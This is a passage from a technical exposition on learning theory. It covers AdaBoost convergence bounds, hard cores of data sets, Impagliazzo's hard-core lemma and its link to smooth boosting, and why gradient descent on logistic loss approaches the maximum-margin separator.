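If the classifiers can express any degree of confidence, boosting can need arbitrarily many rounds even on four examples. Suppose examples 3 and 4 are exact copies of a contradictory pair, so no vote can improve on the starting loss. Now let each classifier be slightly less confident in its mistake on one of the copies, outputting a value of size 1 − s instead of 1. For any s > 0, the infimum of the loss falls to half the starting loss, but the number of rounds needed to get near it grows like 1/s.

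### Competing with a vote of limited size

The infimum of the loss may be the wrong target if getting close to it requires huge coefficients. Schapire had asked whether AdaBoost quickly does as well as any vote whose coefficients are not too large, and Mukherjee and colleagues proved that it does. For any vector w\* with l1 norm B, AdaBoost's average loss is at most ε above that of w\* after at most 13B⁶/ε⁵ rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the number of examples or classifiers.

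The proof tracks two quantities, R and S. R is the logarithm of AdaBoost's loss minus the logarithm of the loss of w\*, and S is the l1 distance from AdaBoost's coefficients to the nearest vector whose loss is no higher than that of w\*.

1. The logarithm of the loss is convex, and its slope along any coordinate is at most the best edge r. Moving a distance S therefore lowers it by at most rS, so r ≥ R/S.
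2. A round with coefficient α increases S by at most α. It lowers R by αY(r), where Y is the function from the half-margin guarantee, and this is at least αr/2. So whenever S grows by some percentage, R falls by at least half that percentage, and R²S never increases.
3. R and S both start at B or less, so R²S is at most B³. The edge is therefore at least R³/B³.
4. A round with edge r lowers R by at least r²/2, which is at least R⁶/(2B⁶). Adding up these falls gives a number of rounds of order B⁶/ε⁵.

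Either the coefficients stay small, which guarantees a large edge, or they grow quickly, which requires large steps that also reduce the loss.

The exponents in AdaBoost's proved bound are probably far too high. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture a bound of order B²/ε. They prove a bound of 3B²/ε for a variant called AdaBoost.S, which scales the whole vote down after a round if that lowers the loss. For B = 2 and ε = 0.1, the proved bounds are 83 million rounds for AdaBoost and 120 for AdaBoost.S. In their experiments the scaling never took effect, so the two algorithms behaved identically.

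### What happens to the margins

On non-separable data, no vote has a positive minimum margin, but boosting still produces positive margins on the easy examples. In the later work on shrinkage, Telgarsky proves that in the mixed case every example outside the hard core eventually has a normalised margin above some positive constant. This holds for AdaBoost with or without shrinkage. The theorem doesn't establish how large the constant is, whether it is the best possible, or how long boosting takes to reach it.

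On the hard core, the values of z converge to finite limits that depend on the loss. Suppose Schapire's example has two copies of example 1, so that two labels disagree with one. The hard core then consists of these three examples, and their loss depends only on u − v. The exponential loss is lowest there at u − v = ½ ln 2 (about 0.35), and the logistic loss at u − v = ln 2 (about 0.69). Both solutions favour the majority label, but the logistic solution favours it more strongly because the logistic loss penalises the one mistake less. The sum of the coefficients grows without limit under either loss, so the normalised margins on the hard core tend to zero.

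This gives loss minimisation an advantage over the algorithms that maximise the minimum margin directly. When γ = 0, a vote with all coefficients at zero is already optimal for those algorithms, and Telgarsky points out that they may stop without doing anything. The capped weightings of Shalev-Shwartz and Singer avoid this by letting the user choose roughly how many examples to give up on. With an ordinary loss, the data determine that number, and a single contradictory pair can bring other examples into the hard core. If h₂ were missing from Schapire's example, example 3 would join the hard core, because using h₁ to classify it correctly would misclassify either example 1 or example 2.

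### Gradient descent follows a ray with an offset

Ji and Telgarsky prove a more precise result for gradient descent. Unlike the boosting theorem, it includes the limiting direction. They study linear classifiers with feature vectors of length at most 1, trained from w = 0 on the average logistic or exponential loss. The hard core is defined as before, with the features in place of the weak classifiers.

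The vectors yᵢxᵢ of the hard-core examples span a subspace, and gradient descent behaves differently inside it and at right angles to it:

- Inside the subspace, the component of w converges to a finite vector v̄, the unique minimiser of the hard-core loss.
- At right angles to it, w grows without limit, at a rate of order ln t. Its direction converges to ū, the unit vector with the largest l2 margin on the remaining examples among all vectors orthogonal to the subspace.

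The path therefore approaches the ray v̄ + sū, for s ≥ 0. If the data are separable, the subspace and v̄ are both zero, and the ray starts at the origin and points in the maximum-margin direction, as Soudry and colleagues had shown. If the hard core is the whole sample, there is no ū, and w converges to v̄.

In Schapire's example with the extra copy of example 1, the hard-core subspace is the line through (1, −1), and ū is (1, 1)/√2. With the logistic loss, v̄ is about (0.35, −0.35), so gradient descent ends up moving along the line u − v = 0.69, with both coefficients growing at the same rate. The limiting direction alone gives the contradictory examples a score of exactly zero, so the trained classifier predicts their majority label because of the offset v̄.

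The bound on the loss comes from comparing gradient descent with a well-chosen point on the ray. Let γ₂ be the l2 margin of ū on the examples outside the hard core, and take the point

v̄ + (ln t/γ₂) ū.

This point has the lowest possible loss on the hard core. On every other example, z is at least ln t − ‖v̄‖₂, so the penalty is at most exp(‖v̄‖₂)/t. A standard argument shows that after t steps of size 1, the loss of gradient descent exceeds the loss at any fixed point by at most that point's squared length divided by 2t. The squared length here is ‖v̄‖₂² + (ln t)²/γ₂², so gradient descent's loss exceeds the infimum by at most order (ln t)²/t.

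This rate is close to boosting's 1/t rate in the mixed case, but it has a different cause. In Schapire's original example, gradient descent keeps u and v equal and follows the ray exactly, without alternating as AdaBoost does. Gradient descent is slow because its step size is fixed while the slope of the loss shrinks, which also happens on separable data.

The offset converges much faster than the direction. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky show that the squared distance to v̄ is at most of order (ln t)²/√t, while their bound on the squared distance between w/‖w‖₂ and ū is of order (ln ln t)/ln t. The same two bounds hold for the vector that minimises the loss among all vectors with norm at most ‖w‖₂. Gradient descent therefore stays close in direction to the solutions of an explicitly regularised problem, much as boosting with small steps does for the l1 norm.

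## How is boosting related to hard-core sets in complexity theory?

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo proved a theorem about functions that are hard to compute, and his proof turned out to contain a boosting algorithm. The inputs are all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and a function f gives each input a label, +1 or −1. A circuit computes a label from the bits with simple logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Call f δ-hard for size s if every circuit of size at most s mislabels at least a fraction δ of the inputs. (Here δ measures hardness, whereas earlier it stood for the precision of a margin.)

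By Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, some of the hardness is always concentrated in a fixed set H containing at least a fraction δ of the inputs. On H, every circuit of a somewhat smaller size s′ is right at most ½ + a of the time, where a is a small advantage chosen beforehand. For a single circuit, such a set is easy to find. As *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) explains, one takes the inputs that the circuit gets wrong and adds equally many that it gets right. The lemma is stronger because the same H works against all the smaller circuits, even though they may err on different inputs.

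Impagliazzo used the lemma to reprove Andrew Yao's XOR lemma, which shows how to make a hard function harder. Suppose f is 0.01-hard and a circuit must predict the product of its labels on 1,000 independent random inputs. The chance that none of the inputs falls in the hard core is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004. If at least one does, the circuit can predict that input's label barely better than chance, and the same is true of the product.

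### Density and smooth distributions

Most proofs first construct a measure, which gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and then extract a set from it. The measure's density δ is the average weight. Drawing inputs with probability proportional to their weights gives a smooth distribution, in which no input has a probability above 1/(δ2ⁿ), or 1/δ times its probability under the uniform distribution. Including each input independently with probability equal to its weight gives a set. *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* (Holenstein, 2005) shows that, with overwhelming probability, every circuit below a large size limit does about as well on this set as on the measure.

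### A game with capped weights

Impagliazzo's paper also includes a proof by Noam Nisan that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. The lecture notes *Amplifying Hardness* (2006) present it as a game between two players, Russell and Noam. Noam picks a circuit of size s′ to maximise the circuit's edge, and Russell picks a distribution of density at least δ to minimise it.

This is the game between training examples and weak classifiers, where the inputs are the examples, the circuits are the classifiers, and the weight on each input is capped. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's capped identity describes the same game, with k = δ2ⁿ. Without the cap, Russell could put all the weight on a few difficult inputs, and the hard core would be tiny.

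Suppose the lemma fails. Then for every allowed distribution, some circuit has advantage a, which is an edge of 2a. By the minimax theorem, a single weighted vote over circuits has an average margin of at least 2a under every allowed distribution. One such distribution is uniform over the fraction δ of inputs with the smallest margins. Since no margin exceeds 1, at most a fraction (1 − a)δ of all inputs can have a margin of a or less.

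The vote may involve a huge number of circuits, so we draw t of them at random, with probability proportional to their coefficients, and take the majority. On an input with margin above a, the majority is wrong with probability less than exp(−ta²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that equals aδ when t = 2 ln(1/(aδ))/a². Therefore, for some draw, the majority is wrong on less than a fraction δ of all inputs. This majority has roughly ts′ gates, which contradicts the hardness of f if s is at least that large.

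The lemma therefore holds with s′ of about s/t. For δ = 0.01 and a = 0.05, t is about 6,100, so a function that is hard for circuits with a million gates has a hard core against circuits with only about 160 gates.

### The dictionary of Klivans and Servedio

The minimax theorem shows that a good vote exists, and a boosting algorithm can build one. Klivans and Servedio, in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, made the correspondence explicit in 1999:

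| Boosting | Hard-core lemma, read in the contrapositive |
|---|---|
| Equally weighted training examples | All 2ⁿ inputs |
| Weak classifier with advantage a | Circuit of size s′ that is right on ½ + a of the weight |
| Cap on the example weights | Minimum density of the hard core |
| Number of rounds | Loss in circuit size |
| Combined classifier with error below δ | Circuit of size s that contradicts the hardness of f |

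Suppose a boosting algorithm runs for k rounds, never gives an input more than c times its weight under the uniform distribution, and combines its classifiers with a circuit of r gates. Then every function that is δ-hard for circuits of size s has a hard-core measure of density 1/c against circuits of size (s − r)/k. If it had none, some circuit of that size would do well in each round, and boosting would combine these circuits into one of size at most s that is more accurate than δ-hardness allows.

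AdaBoost needs few rounds, but it doesn't cap the weight on each input, so it can put most of the weight on a few of them. Algorithms that respect a cap are called smooth boosters. In *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) trace them to a different problem, noisy data, where AdaBoost can put a lot of weight on mislabelled examples. A smooth booster also needs its weak learner to work only on smooth distributions.

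Impagliazzo's original construction is a smooth booster. For each input, it keeps a score N, the number of circuits so far that were right on it minus the number that were wrong. The input's weight is 1 if N is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 as N grows. The algorithm stops when the density drops below δ. At that point, every input that the majority vote gets wrong has weight 1, so the vote is wrong on less than a fraction δ of the inputs.

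As in AdaBoost, each weight is the absolute slope of a loss. This loss is linear for wrong answers, then quadratic, then zero, so its slope never exceeds 1 in size, unlike that of the exponential loss. If the weight falls by aδ per vote, the average loss starts at 1/(2aδ) and drops by at least 3aδ/2 per round, so there are at most 1/(3a²δ²) rounds. In the example above, this bound is 1.3 million rounds, far more than the 6,100 circuits in Nisan's proof.

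Klivans and Servedio reduced the number of rounds to order ln(1/δ)/a² by running one of Yoav Freund's boosting algorithms inside another. This matches Freund's lower bound up to a constant factor, but the nesting lowered the hard-core set's density to order δ/ln(1/δ). *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs* (Lu, Tsai and Wu, 2011) reports that the 2003 journal version of Klivans and Servedio's paper raised the density to δ/2.

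The correspondence also led to a faster algorithm in learning theory. Jeffrey Jackson had found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) when all inputs are equally likely and the learner may ask for the label of any input. The running time of its weak learner grows with the sixth power of c, the cap on the weights. Jackson's booster allowed c to be of order 1/τ², where τ is the target error, while Impagliazzo's keeps it to order 1/τ. By changing the booster, Klivans and Servedio cut the dependence of the total running time on τ from 1/τ¹² to 1/τ⁸. Their nested booster reduced it further, to about 1/τ⁶.

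### Restoring the density by projection

Kale found a simpler smooth booster with equally good parameters in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* (2007). Barak, Hardt and Kale developed it into an efficient algorithm in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*. Every input starts with weight δ. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the inputs that the new circuit gets right by 1 − a, which lowers the density (the average weight). It then multiplies all the weights by a constant and caps them at 1, choosing the constant so that the density returns to δ.

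This correction projects the updated weights to the closest measure of density at least δ in unnormalised relative entropy, the distance that Collins and colleagues used for AdaBoost. Finding the exact constant would require a sum over all 2ⁿ inputs, so the algorithm estimates the density from a random sample and finds the constant by binary search.

To see why few rounds are enough, suppose the final majority vote errs on a set E of density δ. On each input in E, at most half of the circuits are right, but in every round the circuit is right on at least ½ + a of the current weight. The weights in E therefore shrink more slowly than average, and the measure moves towards the one that is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. That measure has density δ, so by the version of Pythagoras's theorem mentioned earlier, the projections cannot increase the distance to it. The distance starts at ln(1/δ) per input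 in E and falls by order a² in each round. Even with approximate projections, slightly more than 4 ln(1/δ)/a² rounds (about 7,400 in the example) rule out such a set E.

### Why the best density is 2δ

A δ-hard function may have no hard core denser than 2δ, because an error rate of one half on a fraction 2δ of the inputs already gives a total error of δ. Holenstein was the first to reach this density, by replacing the majority vote with a randomised one.

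Let S be the 2δ fraction of inputs with the smallest margins under a majority vote, and suppose the average margin on S is just above 0. The vote can still be wrong on most of S. For example, if the margin is −0.01 on 90% of S and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.001, but the vote is wrong on that 90%.

Holenstein's vote gives the correct label with probability ½ + z/(2φ), clipped to the range [0, 1], where z is the input's margin and φ is the largest margin in S. The vote is always right outside S and right more than half the time inside it (50.5% in the example), so its total error is below δ. Fixing the random choices at their best values turns the vote into a deterministic circuit.

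Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, explain the factor of 2 through the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), where z is now the label times an unnormalised score. They prove that the largest density of a measure under which no classifier's correlation with f exceeds ε in size is exactly

min over w of (average hinge loss of w) + ε‖w‖₁.

The correlation here is an average over all inputs, so it equals the edge times the density.

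Suppose a rule predicts +1 when the score exceeds a threshold drawn at random between −1 and 1. For z in that range, the rule is wrong with probability (1 − z)/2, which is half the hinge loss. If every such rule has an error of at least δ, every vote has an average hinge loss of at least 2δ, so a hard core of density 2δ must exist. Holenstein's randomised vote is the same rule with the scores divided by φ.

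| Proof | Density | Order of the size loss, s/s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo | δ | 1/(a²δ²) |
| Nisan | δ | ln(1/(aδ))/a² |
| Klivans and Servedio | order δ/ln(1/δ) | ln(1/δ)/a² |
| Holenstein | 2δ | n/a² |
| Barak and colleagues | δ, or 2δ with Holenstein's method | ln(1/δ)/a² |

The factor of 2 also matters when no available classifier is perfect. If the best one has error Δ, its edge under a measure of density D is at least 1 − 2Δ/D, which is positive when D exceeds 2Δ. Feldman (2009), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*, uses this to show that a construction with the optimal density can boost a suitable weak learner to an error close to Δ. A construction without the factor of 2 would guarantee only about 2Δ.

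Hard cores exist even without assuming that the function f is hard. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) splits the inputs into a few pieces that a small circuit can tell apart. On each piece of reasonable size, small circuits cannot distinguish f from a coin with a fixed bias. If the rarer label makes up a share b of a piece, the piece contains a hard core of density 2b. When f is δ-hard, the average of b is at least δ, since otherwise predicting each piece's more common label would be too accurate. Joining the pieces' hard cores then gives a hard core of density 2δ again.

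### Is the loss in circuit size necessary?

Lu and colleagues showed that any proof of the lemma that only combines the outputs of the small circuits must use on the order of ln(1/δ)/a² of them. A different kind of proof might have avoided the loss, and ruling that out appeared to require lower bounds on circuit size that they considered far out of reach.

Blanc and colleagues avoided this obstacle with a counting argument, which shows that a suitable function exists without identifying it. Every circuit of size s computes this function incorrectly on at least 1% of inputs, but on every set of constant density, some circuit of size on the order of a²s computes it with advantage a. No method of proof can therefore avoid the loss of a factor of 1/a² in circuit size.

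The argument starts with a majority vote over k bits, each +1 or −1. A function that depends on only half of the bits agrees with the majority on less than 80% of inputs. But on any set of constant density, some single bit has an advantage of order 1/√k in predicting the majority. This is because the average advantage of the k bits on each input is the absolute value of their sum divided by k. That absolute value is typically about √k, and too few inputs have a much smaller one to fill the set. So with k about 1/a², some single bit has an advantage of order a on any such set, while agreeing with the majority on 80% of inputs requires order 1/a² bits.

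Blanc and colleagues then replace each bit with a different, hard-to-compute function of its own block of bits. Computing one of these functions gives the small advantage, while a good approximation takes about as many gates as computing on the order of k of them. Most of the proof shows that a circuit can't save gates by approximating many of the functions badly.

Kumar's simpler proof uses a random junta, a function that depends only on the first k of the n bits and has random labels. With high probability, even 51% accuracy requires a circuit with order 2ᵏ/k gates. A smaller circuit can achieve a small advantage a over random guessing by dividing the 2ᵏ patterns into groups of about 1/a² and predicting the more common label in each. Among 1/a² random labels, one label typically leads by about 1/a, which gives an advantage of order a. The circuit only has to distinguish a²2ᵏ groups, so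 it is smaller by a factor of about a².

With an extra step, Kumar extends this from equally likely inputs to every distribution, smooth or not. Kumar's result requires s to be slightly larger than 1/a², so when a = 1/√n it covers nearly the full range of circuit sizes, whereas the result of Blanc and colleagues covers none. It is still not known whether the remaining factor ln(1/δ) is also necessary.

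### The cost in training examples

Smooth boosting can also require more data than ordinary boosting. Blanc and colleagues construct learning problems in which m examples are enough for advantage a under any smooth distribution, but any learner, however long it runs, needs about m/a² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach 99% accuracy under equal weights. Existing smooth boosters match this bound.

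If m examples are enough for a weak learner with advantage a under every distribution, then order m/a examples suffice for 99% accuracy. However, the known method that achieves this bound is too slow to use, and existing efficient boosters of the ordinary kind need order m/a² examples. With a = 0.05, these bounds are 20 and 400 times m, ignoring constants.

### Comparison with the hard core of a data set

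The hard core of a data set, which determines how fast boosting reduces the loss, requires every edge to be exactly zero, while Impagliazzo's lemma allows edges of up to 2a. For example, the three-by-three data have an empty hard core, but the whole sample is a hard-core set under equal weights if edges of up to 1/3 are allowed.

A data set also has a single, largest hard core. Impagliazzo's sets aren't unique, since exchanging a few inputs changes every edge only slightly, and there is no useful largest one. If all the edges are strictly below the limit, every input can receive a tiny positive weight without pushing any edge over the limit. It then matters little which inputs have positive weight, so the lemma requires a minimum density instead.

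## Why does gradient descent on the logistic loss approach the maximum-margin separator?

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches the l2 maximum-margin direction, and their theorem also describes how the weight vector w gets there. To keep the formulas short, we replace each feature vector xᵢ by yᵢxᵢ, so that every label is +1 and zᵢ = w·xᵢ.

### The theorem

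If we scale w so that its smallest zᵢ is 1, its minimum l2 margin is 1/‖w‖₂. The separator with the largest margin is therefore the shortest vector that gives every example a z of at least 1:

minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin problem of the support vector machine. Its solution ŵ has length 1/γ₂, where γ₂ is the l2 maximum margin. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps of gradient descent

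w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. (The exceptions have probability zero if the points come from a continuous distribution, and even there ρ grows no faster than ln ln t.) The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The data are separable.
- The loss is smooth and falls strictly towards zero, and its slope has an exponential tail, meaning that it approaches −c exp(−az) for some positive constants a and c. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify.
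- The step size is fixed and less than 2/(βσ²), where β is the largest curvature of the loss and σ² is the largest value of Σᵢ (xᵢ·u)² over unit vectors u.

For the logistic loss, β = 1/4, so the limit on the step size is 8/σ². The curvature of the exponential loss has no upper bound, but any step size below 1 divided by the initial loss works. Wu and colleagues later studied arbitrarily large step sizes, as *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) recounts.

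The starting point doesn't affect the limit, but the optimiser and a constant term b in the score can. The theorem still holds if we treat b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖₂² + b². The usual support vector machine leaves b out of the penalty, so the two separators generally differ.

### Why the closest examples take over

With the exponential loss and step size η, each step adds η Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ)xᵢ to w. If the direction of w converges, then w is roughly gv, where g is a growing number and v is the vector in the limiting direction whose smallest v·xᵢ is 1. The coefficient exp(−zᵢ) is then roughly exp(−g v·xᵢ). When g = 10, an example with v·xᵢ = 2 has less than 0.005% of the influence of one with v·xᵢ = 1.

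In the long run, therefore, only the support vectors move w appreciably. Each step adds positive multiples of them, and the starting point becomes negligible as w grows. This gives

v = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless v·xᵢ = 1.

These are the optimality conditions of the hard-margin problem. To check that they are sufficient, take any other vector u with u·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Then

v·u = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ·u ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ·v = ‖v‖₂².

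Since v·u is at most ‖v‖₂‖u‖₂, u is at least as long as v. Hence v = ŵ.

The logarithm comes from the shrinking slope of the loss. Each support vector's z grows at a rate proportional to exp(−z), and the equation dz/dt = exp(−z) has the solution z = ln t, up to a term that vanishes as t grows.

This argument assumes that the direction converges. The full proof avoids the assumption by substituting ŵ ln t into the update. At each step, ŵ ln t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the leading contribution of the support vectors. An example with ŵ·xᵢ = θ > 1 contributes only on the order of t^(−θ), which has a finite sum over all steps. For almost all data sets the remaining errors also have a finite sum, so ρ stays bounded.

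### Two points, solved exactly

The calculation is easiest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small and t becomes continuous time. Take the points (1, 2) and (1, −1), with their labels already absorbed, and start from w = 0. The exponential loss gives

dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁ − 2w₂) + exp(−w₁ + w₂),

dw₂/dt = 2 exp(−w₁ − 2w₂) − exp(−w₁ + w₂).

The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (1, 0), because both points have z = 1 at ŵ and (1, 0) = ⅓(1, 2) + ⅔(1, −1). The maximum margin γ₂ is therefore 1.

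At first both points have equal influence, and w sets off along their sum, (2, 1), a direction with a minimum margin of only 0.45. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the path that w follows:

exp(3w₂) = 2 − exp(w₂ − 2w₁).

As w₁ grows, the last term vanishes and w₂ tends to (ln 2)/3, about 0.231. The first equation then becomes dw₁/dt ≈ 1.89 exp(−w₁), so w₁ grows like ln(1.89t).

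| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Angle to (1, 0), in radians | Minimum l2 margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.920 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 7.54 | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.45 | 0.231 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.000001 |

The second weight settles where the two points' pulls on it cancel. Per unit of influence, (1, 2) pulls it up twice as hard as (1, −1) pulls it down, so the pulls cancel when (1, −1) has twice the influence, which happens when its z is ln 2 lower than that of (1, 2). This difference stays fixed as w grows, so its effect on the direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/‖w‖₂.

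The normalised example weights converge to 1/3 and 2/3, which are the coefficients of the two points in ŵ. AdaBoost's weights, however, never converge on separable data. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all data sets, the remainder ρ also converges if the support vectors span the data. In this example it converges to (0.64, 0.23).

### The loss falls quickly, the direction turns slowly

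For almost all data sets, the loss after t steps of gradient descent is of order 1/t, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction and the gap between the current margin and the maximum are of order 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues give a construction that attains these rates. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the angle to the maximum-margin direction only halves. Reducing that angle to 0.001 radians would take until about t = 10¹⁰⁰. Varying the step size can reduce the margin gap to order 1/t, as *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) notes.

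On a computer, gradient descent may never get close to the maximum-margin separator. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reports an experiment with six images of handwritten digits in which the weights stopped changing because the gradient had become too small for the number format.

But a classifier can reach a good margin long before it reaches the maximum margin. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, shows this for m examples with feature vectors of length at most 1. Let ε be the average exponential loss after gradient flow has run for time t from w = 0.

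1. The loss satisfies ε ≤ 1/(γ₂²t), because it falls at a rate of at least γ₂²ε².
2. A vector of length ln(1/ε)/γ₂ in the maximum-margin direction has a loss of at most ε. Gradient flow never moves away from a point whose loss is no higher than its own, so ‖w‖₂ is at most twice this length.
3. No example's penalty exceeds mε, so every zᵢ is at least ln(1/ε) − ln m.

Dividing the bound on zᵢ by the bound on ‖w‖₂ gives

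minimum margin ≥ (γ₂/2)(1 − ln m/ln(1/ε)).

By time m²/γ₂², every example therefore has a margin of at least γ₂/4. With 1,000 examples and γ₂ = 0.01, that time is t = 10¹⁰. A bound of 1/ln t on the distance to the best direction would guarantee a positive margin only after about t = e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. Shamir uses a version of this argument to bound the error on new data at every finite time.

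The direction can also get roughly close to the maximum-margin direction early in training. In the two-point example, the angle between them falls from 0.46 to 0.077 by t = 10. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) finds similar behaviour in simulations and proves a bound on the time needed to reach rough alignment, defined as a cosine of γ₂ in general and about √γ₂ on favourable data. The bound is doubly exponential, so the simulations are better evidence of early alignment than the theorem.

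### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy improves

Soudry and colleagues point out that the loss on a validation set, examples kept out of training, can mislead practitioners, who often use it to decide when to stop training. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, so that ŵ·x = −c for some c > 0, that example's z is about −c ln t. Its logistic loss then grows like c ln t, although its predicted label stays the same.

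Suppose the validation set for the two-point example consists of (−1, 0) and (1, −20), again with labels absorbed. At t = 10, the classifier gets both wrong, and their average logistic loss is 2.4. At about t = 53, w₁ overtakes 20w₂ and the classifier starts to classify (1, −20) correctly. By t = 1,000,000, the error rate has halved, but the average loss has tripled to 7.2 because the classifier has become much more confident in its remaining mistake.

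Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a neural network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise monitoring the validation error instead of the loss. The network was not a linear classifier, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Even for linear classifiers, the theorem guarantees a larger margin in the limit but doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

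### What heavier tails change

The exponential tail of the logistic loss removes the influence of distant examples. The loss 1/z, by contrast, has slope −1/z², so an example with twice the z of the closest one has a quarter of the closest one's influence, however large w becomes.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, solve a case with the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) and a loss that equals 1/z for z > 1. Gradient flow gives

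dw₁/dt = 1/w₁² and dw₂/dt = 1/(2w₂²),

so w₁³ grows like 3t and w₂³ like 1.5t. The ratio w₁/w₂ tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, whereas the maximum-margin direction has ratio 2. The limiting margin is 0.78 instead of 0.89. For the loss 1/z^b, the ratio is 2^(b/(b+2)), which approaches 2 only as b grows.

The margin can fall much further short of the maximum when some examples are far more numerous than others. Suppose the data contain (1, 0) once and (0, 1) a thousand times. The loss 1/z leads to w₂ = 10w₁ and a margin of 0.10, although the maximum is 0.71. Under the exponential loss, w₂ exceeds w₁ by ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the direction still converges to (1, 1).

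The same calculation explains the effect of giving some examples more weight in the loss. Multiplying exp(−z) by c is equivalent to lowering z by ln c, a fixed shift that becomes negligible relative to z as z grows. Multiplying 1/z by c is equivalent to dividing z by c, and that proportional change stays the same however large z becomes. In the experiment with six digits, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* compared the normalised weight vectors from weighted and unweighted training. They were about 0.06 apart when training halted with the logistic loss, but more than 0.22 apart and still moving further apart with a loss that had a polynomial tail.

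This lasting effect can be useful when the proportions of the two labels differ between training and use. Designers weight examples to correct for such differences, and a loss with a polynomial tail lets the weights affect the limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, in one such setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8.

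Gradient descent can also reach the maximum margin when the loss's tail isn't exactly exponential. Nacson and colleagues prove this for a large family of losses whose slopes shrink faster than any power of z, assuming that w and the gradient both converge in direction. Within this family, they find that the exponential tail gives the best guaranteed rate for a fixed step size. If the slope is −exp(−√z), w grows like (ln t)² instead of ln t, but the differences between the support vectors' values of z grow like ln t instead of staying bounded, so the margin gap is again of order 1/ln t, with a larger constant. If the slope is −exp(−z²), w grows only like √(ln t), and the guaranteed gap shrinks only like 1/√(ln t).

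### The l2 regularisation path

A more general way to find the limiting direction is to compare gradient descent with the l2 regularisation path. Each point w(B) on this path minimises the loss among vectors with l2 norm at most B. Boosting with small steps approximately follows the corresponding l1 path, which bounds the l1 norm instead.

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that, on separable data, gradient descent and the regularization path converge to the same direction whenever either converges to a direction. This holds for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, if the step size is small enough. A similar result holds for non-separable data outside the hard core.

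Half of the proof uses the fact that gradient descent never moves away from a point with a lower loss. While ‖w‖₂ is at most B, the loss at w(B) is no higher than the loss at w, so no step increases the distance to w(B). Suppose that gradient descent approaches a direction ū, while w(B) keeps pointing elsewhere for arbitrarily large B. Gradient descent then passes close to the point on the ray along ū that is nearest to w(B). Continuing from there to radius B takes it farther from w(B), which contradicts the fact that no step increases that distance.

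The path doesn't depend on any algorithm, so its limit is easier to find. Nacson and colleagues quote a condition from Rosset, Zhu and Hastie under which the path leads to the maximum margin. For a loss ℓ, the ratio ℓ((1 − ε)z)/ℓ(z) must grow without limit as z grows, for every ε between 0 and 1. The same comparison as for the l1 path explains why. Here the worst example's penalty is ℓ((1 − ε)γ₂B), and the maximum-margin vector's loss is at most mℓ(γ₂B).

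For the exponential loss, the ratio is exp(εz), which grows without limit, while for 1/z it is the constant 1/(1 − ε). Together with the theorem of Ji and colleagues, the condition implies that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for every convex, strictly decreasing loss that satisfies it, without assuming in advance that the direction converges.

Ji and colleagues also show that other losses can fail to maximise the margin. With the loss 1/z^b, the direction always converges, but on some data sets of m examples its margin is only of order m^(−1/(b+1)), while the maximum margin does not shrink with m. They also construct a convex loss that alternates between stretches of exp(−z) and 1/z. With this loss, the path keeps swinging back and forth, so neither it nor gradient descent has a limiting direction.

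### Losses that reach zero

Support vector machines usually train on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is zero when z ≥ 1. Gradient descent on this loss stops once every example has z ≥ 1, and where it stops depends on the starting point and the step size.

For the points (1, 2) and (1, −1), gradient descent on the total hinge loss with step size 1 moves from w = 0 to (2, 1) in one step. The values of z are then 4 and 1, so the loss is zero and training ends with a margin of 0.45. Infinitely small steps from the same start would end at (1, 0), the maximum-margin solution, but a run that started at (2, 1) would stay there.

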